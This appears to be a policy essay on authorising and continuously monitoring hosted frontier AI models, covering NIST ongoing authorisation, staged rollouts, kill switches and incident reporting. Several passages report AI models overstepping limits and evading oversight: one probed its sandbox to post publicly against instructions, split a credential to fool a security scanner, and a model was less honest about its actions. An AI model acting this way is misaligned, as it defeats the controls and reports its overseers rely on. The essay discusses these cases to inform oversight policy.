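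None of this proves that the June order was retaliation. Rasser proposes giving the agency's leaders fixed terms, protecting its budget, requiring written findings and letting courts review them. These protections would make favouritism easier to detect and harder to practise, but a determined president could still appoint sympathetic leaders. Refusing to create an agency would not remove the danger, because the executive branch has already restricted a model without one.

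How much review harms a developer's competitiveness depends on what the developer can do while it waits. Suppose it releases five models in a row and each spends 30 days in review. If work on later models continues as normal, each release is 30 days late and the delay doesn't accumulate. If the developer needs each model to help build the next and can't use it during review, the fifth is 5 × 30 = 150 days late. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so 150 days could use up most of a six-month lead. The leaked limits on employees' use of models under review would make the second case more likely.

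Amodei's waiting period would deliberately cause this kind of delay. At 60 to 90 days per model, five models would wait a total of 300 to 450 days. Amodei also wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad. If those controls failed, the waiting period could slow American developers without slowing Chinese ones. Trump has used the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. Rasser shares the concern about competition but blames unpredictability, because a customer who might lose access to a model overnight has a reason to choose a slightly weaker Chinese model that the US government can't switch off.

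Federal and state governments also disagree about who should make the rules. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft Great American AI Act the best federal safety framework so far, but considers it harmful overall as written because it would override so many state laws. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws too. Amodei now writes that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, and that complying with it should not protect a company from negligence lawsuits.

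The November elections improved the prospects for legislation, but Trump's opposition to binding rules remains the main obstacle. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs, since concern about AI crosses party lines. But Trump could veto it, and an override takes 67 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats, and 290 in the House, where they will have at least 250. Wiblin expects more support for narrower measures, such as protecting model weights from theft and requiring companies to report incidents.

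## Can an authorisation stay valid after release?

A pre-release review can assess only the model, safeguards and users that exist at the time. Within a month, the developer may have retrained the model, customers may have connected it to new tools, and somebody may have published a jailbreak. Federal agencies handle changes like these through ongoing authorisation, in which the authorising official keeps deciding whether a system's risk is still acceptable.

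### What ongoing authorisation requires

NIST requires that the system has received an initial authorisation based on a complete review, as for the continuous ATO, and that the agency monitors the system's controls with enough rigour and at suitable intervals. Once both conditions are met, the official signs a new decision making clear that the old end date no longer applies.

After that, the official reviews the system again either on a schedule, which might be quarterly, or immediately after an event that the agency has listed in advance, such as a new threat, a rise in the number of deficiencies or a change of official. If the risk is still tolerable, the authorisation continues. If not, the official can start a reauthorisation of the whole system or only the affected part, or can withdraw approval if the owner has broken its terms.

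Suppose the benefits agency learns that a criminal group is targeting it. The claims system hasn't changed, but NIST counts specific and credible threat information as a change in the system's environment. The deputy director could order new tests of the login controls and reuse the existing evidence for everything else.

A company that hosts a model is in some ways better placed than the agency to carry out ongoing authorisation. NIST considers ongoing authorisation impractical unless much of the monitoring is automatic, and every request to a hosted model already passes through computers that the developer or its partners run. But for moderate- and high-impact systems, NIST also expects someone sufficiently independent to produce and analyse the information that reaches the authorising official, whereas developers mostly monitor their own models.

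### How often to recheck each control

Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues' *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (2011), known as SP 800-137, recommends that agencies check a security control more often if it changes frequently, performs a critical function, has a known weakness or protects a high-impact system. News of a new attack can also justify extra checks for a while.

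Parts of a single control can need checking at different intervals. An agency rarely changes the types of account it uses, so it can check those infrequently, but people leave often, so it should check more frequently that their accounts are closed. At the claims agency, the contractor accounts also have a known weakness until the repair is finished, which is a good reason for the weekly check.

A developer could apply the same reasoning to a hosted model. The intervals here are invented.

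| What to recheck | Reason | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for vetting customers | They seldom change | Yearly |
| Ability to halt the model | Staff seldom use it, but it is critical | Monthly drill |
| Staff access to the weights | People join and leave | Weekly |
| Classifiers | Attackers adapt, and every customer's traffic depends on them | Daily, with planted harmful requests |

The daily test can use only a sample of possible requests, and NIST warns that a sample may miss variations in the full population. A thousand planted requests in English would reveal little about the classifiers' performance in Hindi. NIST also compares measurements from untested controls to readings from an uncalibrated scale. If alerts fall by half, attackers may have given up, or the monitor may be missing more attacks. Planted requests help distinguish the two because the company knows how many alerts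 they should produce.

In NIST's example reporting schedule, the authorising official gets a full report every month, while network administrators watch screens that update every minute. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months. Its executives may well see newer results between reports, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has reconsidered keeping a model available.

### Which changes a developer can detect

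At least six kinds of change to a hosted model could count as significant under the NIST RMF, and the developer will notice some of them much more easily than others.

| Change | Can the developer detect it? |
|---|---|
| New weights | Yes, because it makes the change |
| New tools | Yes for its own tools; only partly for customers' tools |
| Longer autonomous runs | Mostly, though a customer can link many short sessions together |
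| A new customer group | Partly; another company may sell the access |
| A new way past the safeguards | Only if monitoring catches it or somebody reports it |
| A better method of drawing out abilities | Only by following outside research and repeating old tests |

New weights need a review even when the developer expects an improvement. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. GPT-6 Astra had launched less than a month earlier, so even a recent approval of one version was poor evidence about the next.

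Longer runs can make the same weights more dangerous. Suppose a model has a 0.01% chance of a harmful action at each step, independently of the other steps. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 1%. Over 10,000 steps it is:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

Persistence can also change what the model tries. OpenAI told its long-running model to post the results of one test only to Slack, but the test's own instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site. The model followed the test's instructions and spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox that would let it post there, whereas earlier models had given up. In another case, the model split a login credential in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it. A monitor that judges each action separately can miss this kind of evasion, so OpenAI added one that follows the whole run and can pause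 it. An authorisation for one-hour tasks should therefore not automatically extend to tasks that last a week.

The last two changes in the table are the hardest to catch. A criminal who finds a jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret. A researcher might discover how to get much better hacking performance out of an existing model, and nothing in the developer's records would change. Scheduled reviews help because they make the developer repeat its tests even when it has no reason for concern.

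### What NIST found about monitoring AI

NIST's own study of AI monitoring does not yet offer developers a schedule or a list of triggers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report also known as NIST AI 800-4, drew on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. They sorted monitoring into six categories:

- whether the system still works as intended
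- whether the service runs consistently
- how people interact with it
- whether it is secure against attack and misuse
- whether it complies with laws and policies
- what large-scale effects it has on people

Participants wanted baselines for normal performance and thresholds for how far a system could depart from them before someone had to act. They also said that developers can see little of other companies' applications. More detailed records would help, but would also expose more about users. Rao and colleagues list only one barrier specifically under security monitoring, the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour.

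An authorising official would have to settle many of the unanswered questions, including how often to monitor, what should trigger a new evaluation, when to stop evaluating an old model, and who must fix the problems that monitoring finds. The study reports the views of invited practitioners from spring 2025, so it cannot show how common each problem is, and developers have expanded their monitoring since then. Even so, developers lack guidance on what to consider when deciding how often to check a model, whereas agencies have such guidance for account reviews.

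### What developers promise to reassess

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework provides for reviews both after certain events and on a schedule. For models covered by the EU AI Act, OpenAI will update its safety report if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, such as a serious incident. It will also consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. Between full assessments it "may" run lighter tests, for instance when it releases an updated model.

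The six-month check has exceptions. OpenAI will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU Code. Under the first exception, OpenAI could overlook a rise in risk from better attackers, although the rule on undermined reasons might still cover it. The second depends on the company's plans, which can change, as GPT-6.1 Astra shows. A new model would get its own assessment, but customers might keep using the old model, whose report would be outdated.

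These commitments and Anthropic's similar ones are a reasonable start, but words such as "materially" and "significantly" let the developer decide whether it has reached the trigger. Numerical triggers set in advance would leave less room for dispute.

### From 100 users to everyone

Suppose the company with the hacking model wants to release the model to the public in three stages. The company defines a serious failure as an attack by the model on a forbidden target, or substantial help to a customer who is planning one. A partial jailbreak gives a customer some forbidden help but no working attack. The company and all the figures are invented.

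| Stage | Condition for starting | Trigger for going back |
|---|---|---|
| 100 vetted users for four weeks | The monitor catches 95% of planted failures, and staff halt the model within five minutes in a drill | One serious failure: stop all access |
| 10,000 verified users for eight weeks | No serious failure in the first stage's 20,000 tasks | One serious failure, or six partial jailbreaks in a week: return to 100 users |
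| Everyone | No serious failure in the second stage, and no universal jailbreak after 1,000 hours of attempts by outsiders | One serious failure or a universal jailbreak: return to 10,000 users |

The first stage has 20,000 tasks because each user runs 50 a week. If none of them fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 20,000, or 0.015%. At the same pace, 10,000 users would run two million tasks in four weeks, which could include:

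2,000,000 × 0.00015 = 300 serious failures.

Running both stages for longer would not reduce the number of failures that could occur in the second. If a trial of *n* tasks has no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. A stage 100 times as large has 100*n* tasks, so it could have about 300 failures whatever the value of *n*. A stage only ten times as large could have about 30, so the company should add a stage with 1,000 users if it cannot tolerate many failures.

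The rule for going back also limits the damage if the company notices a failure quickly. At the highest rate the trial allows, the second stage would produce about 11 serious failures a day. The company might stop after the first if detection takes an hour, but there could be 75 if it takes a week.

The company also needs to calculate how often a limit of six partial jailbreaks a week would trigger. If it tolerates an average of two a week and they occur independently, chance alone will produce six or more in about 1.7% of weeks, or roughly one false alarm a year. If the true average rises to six, the rule has about a 55% chance of triggering in any given week. A limit of four would raise that chance to 85% but cause about seven false alarms a year.

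Access should narrow automatically as soon as a trigger occurs, and widen again only when the executive who approved the model signs a new decision. The company should also treat a broken monitor as a trigger, as an authorising official could.

OpenAI did something similar with its long-running model. After pausing access, it recreated a few situations in which the model had misbehaved and tested the new safeguards on them. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion in the following weeks. The test was small and the model did not always repeat its original behaviour, so it was sensible to keep access limited.

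### What a short trial cannot reveal

The first 100 users of a staged release may include nobody who wants to misuse the model. If one in 1,000 ordinary customers wanted to, a random group of 100 would have only about a 9.5% chance of including at least one of them, and vetting should lower that chance. A million users would include about 1,000. The first stage therefore tests mostly for accidents and bad behaviour by the model. A patient attacker can also behave well until access widens.

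Some harm appears only after the trial ends. If a hospital discovers a break-in three months after it happened, a company deciding whether to expand after a four-week trial won't yet know about it. The company should keep collecting reports about earlier stages and apply the trigger when a late one arrives. Customers also change how they work as they come to trust a model. Someone who checks every line of its code in the first week may check very little by the tenth.

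### Withdrawing a hosted model

Pausing a model is far more disruptive for a million customers who may have built it into their work than for 100 testers. The June shutdown of Fable 5 left customers without it for more than two weeks. An OpenAI report on a much shorter outage describes how a faulty configuration update caused errors across ChatGPT, the company's programming tool Codex and the platform through which other businesses use its models. Returning to the earlier configuration restored service, but a separate bug then caused a second disruption. Developers should therefore practise returning to an earlier version before they need to.

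False alarms add to the cost. Suppose a one-day pause costs customers $20 million, and an alert has a 20% chance of being real. The pause is worthwhile if it would prevent more than:

$20 million ÷ 0.2 = $100 million in damage.

A developer can make a pause less disruptive by switching off only the dangerous function or by moving customers to an older model. It should also tell customers beforehand what could lead to a withdrawal, so that a hospital, for example, can keep a manual procedure ready. Without such preparations, the developer may feel unable to withdraw a model that it would not have approved for release. FedRAMP's reviewers faced a similar problem with GCC High.

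OpenAI has built a system called Control Room to stop models quickly in its own research. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how the system gives each research job an identification number. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the computers running the model check whether that job still has permission. Once Control Room receives an order to stop a job, it blocks further output within 35 seconds. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* attributes the delay to a temporary store of permissions, which OpenAI uses to handle the volume of requests.

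If Control Room fails, the system refuses all requests. OpenAI also requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. This is close to an authorisation that computers enforce continuously, but it covers research, not the public service. OpenAI has separate tools for that.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automatic monitor triggers the stop. OpenAI has not published how often it has used the system or how many false alarms have stopped a job. Under the targets it set in August, raising an alert and ruling out a false alarm could take an hour, so the 35 seconds would be about 1% of the total.

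In the September breach, most of the delay came after the alert. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, monitoring flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run continued for more than two hours. Control Room would have helped if staff were struggling to stop the run, but not if they were still deciding whether to. Early detection can matter much more than being able to stop a run quickly. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring, the alert came more than 30 hours before the agents had broken in.

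### Harm that continues after a shutdown

Stopping a model prevents new output but does not recall what it has already produced. OpenAI's long-running model posted a better way to train a small language model to a public contest on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries in the contest cited it. The method was harmless, but a working attack could have spread in the same way.

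A program that the model has started may keep running after the developer cuts off access to the model. CIOL notes that a research job can continue after Control Room cuts off its access. The developer may therefore need to stop other programs, cancel stolen passwords and find out which outside systems the model reached. A customer who has already saved the instructions for an attack may be able to continue with an open-weight model, which nobody can recall.

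Other people need to hear about a serious incident even after the developer has stopped the model. The Paypers reported that developers have 15 days to report such an incident under California's SB 53, and will have 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act once it is in force. OpenAI commits in its governance framework to meeting applicable deadlines but does not set a shorter one of its own.

The shorter deadline gives officials an earlier warning, though the developer may not yet know the cause. Both deadlines apply only to critical safety incidents, so a new jailbreak that has not led to serious harm would probably not have to be reported. Victims may also learn of an incident too late if the developer reports it only to the state. If a model has given an intruder access to a hospital's network, the hospital needs to know within hours, so the developer should set a separate, much shorter deadline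 for warning victims.
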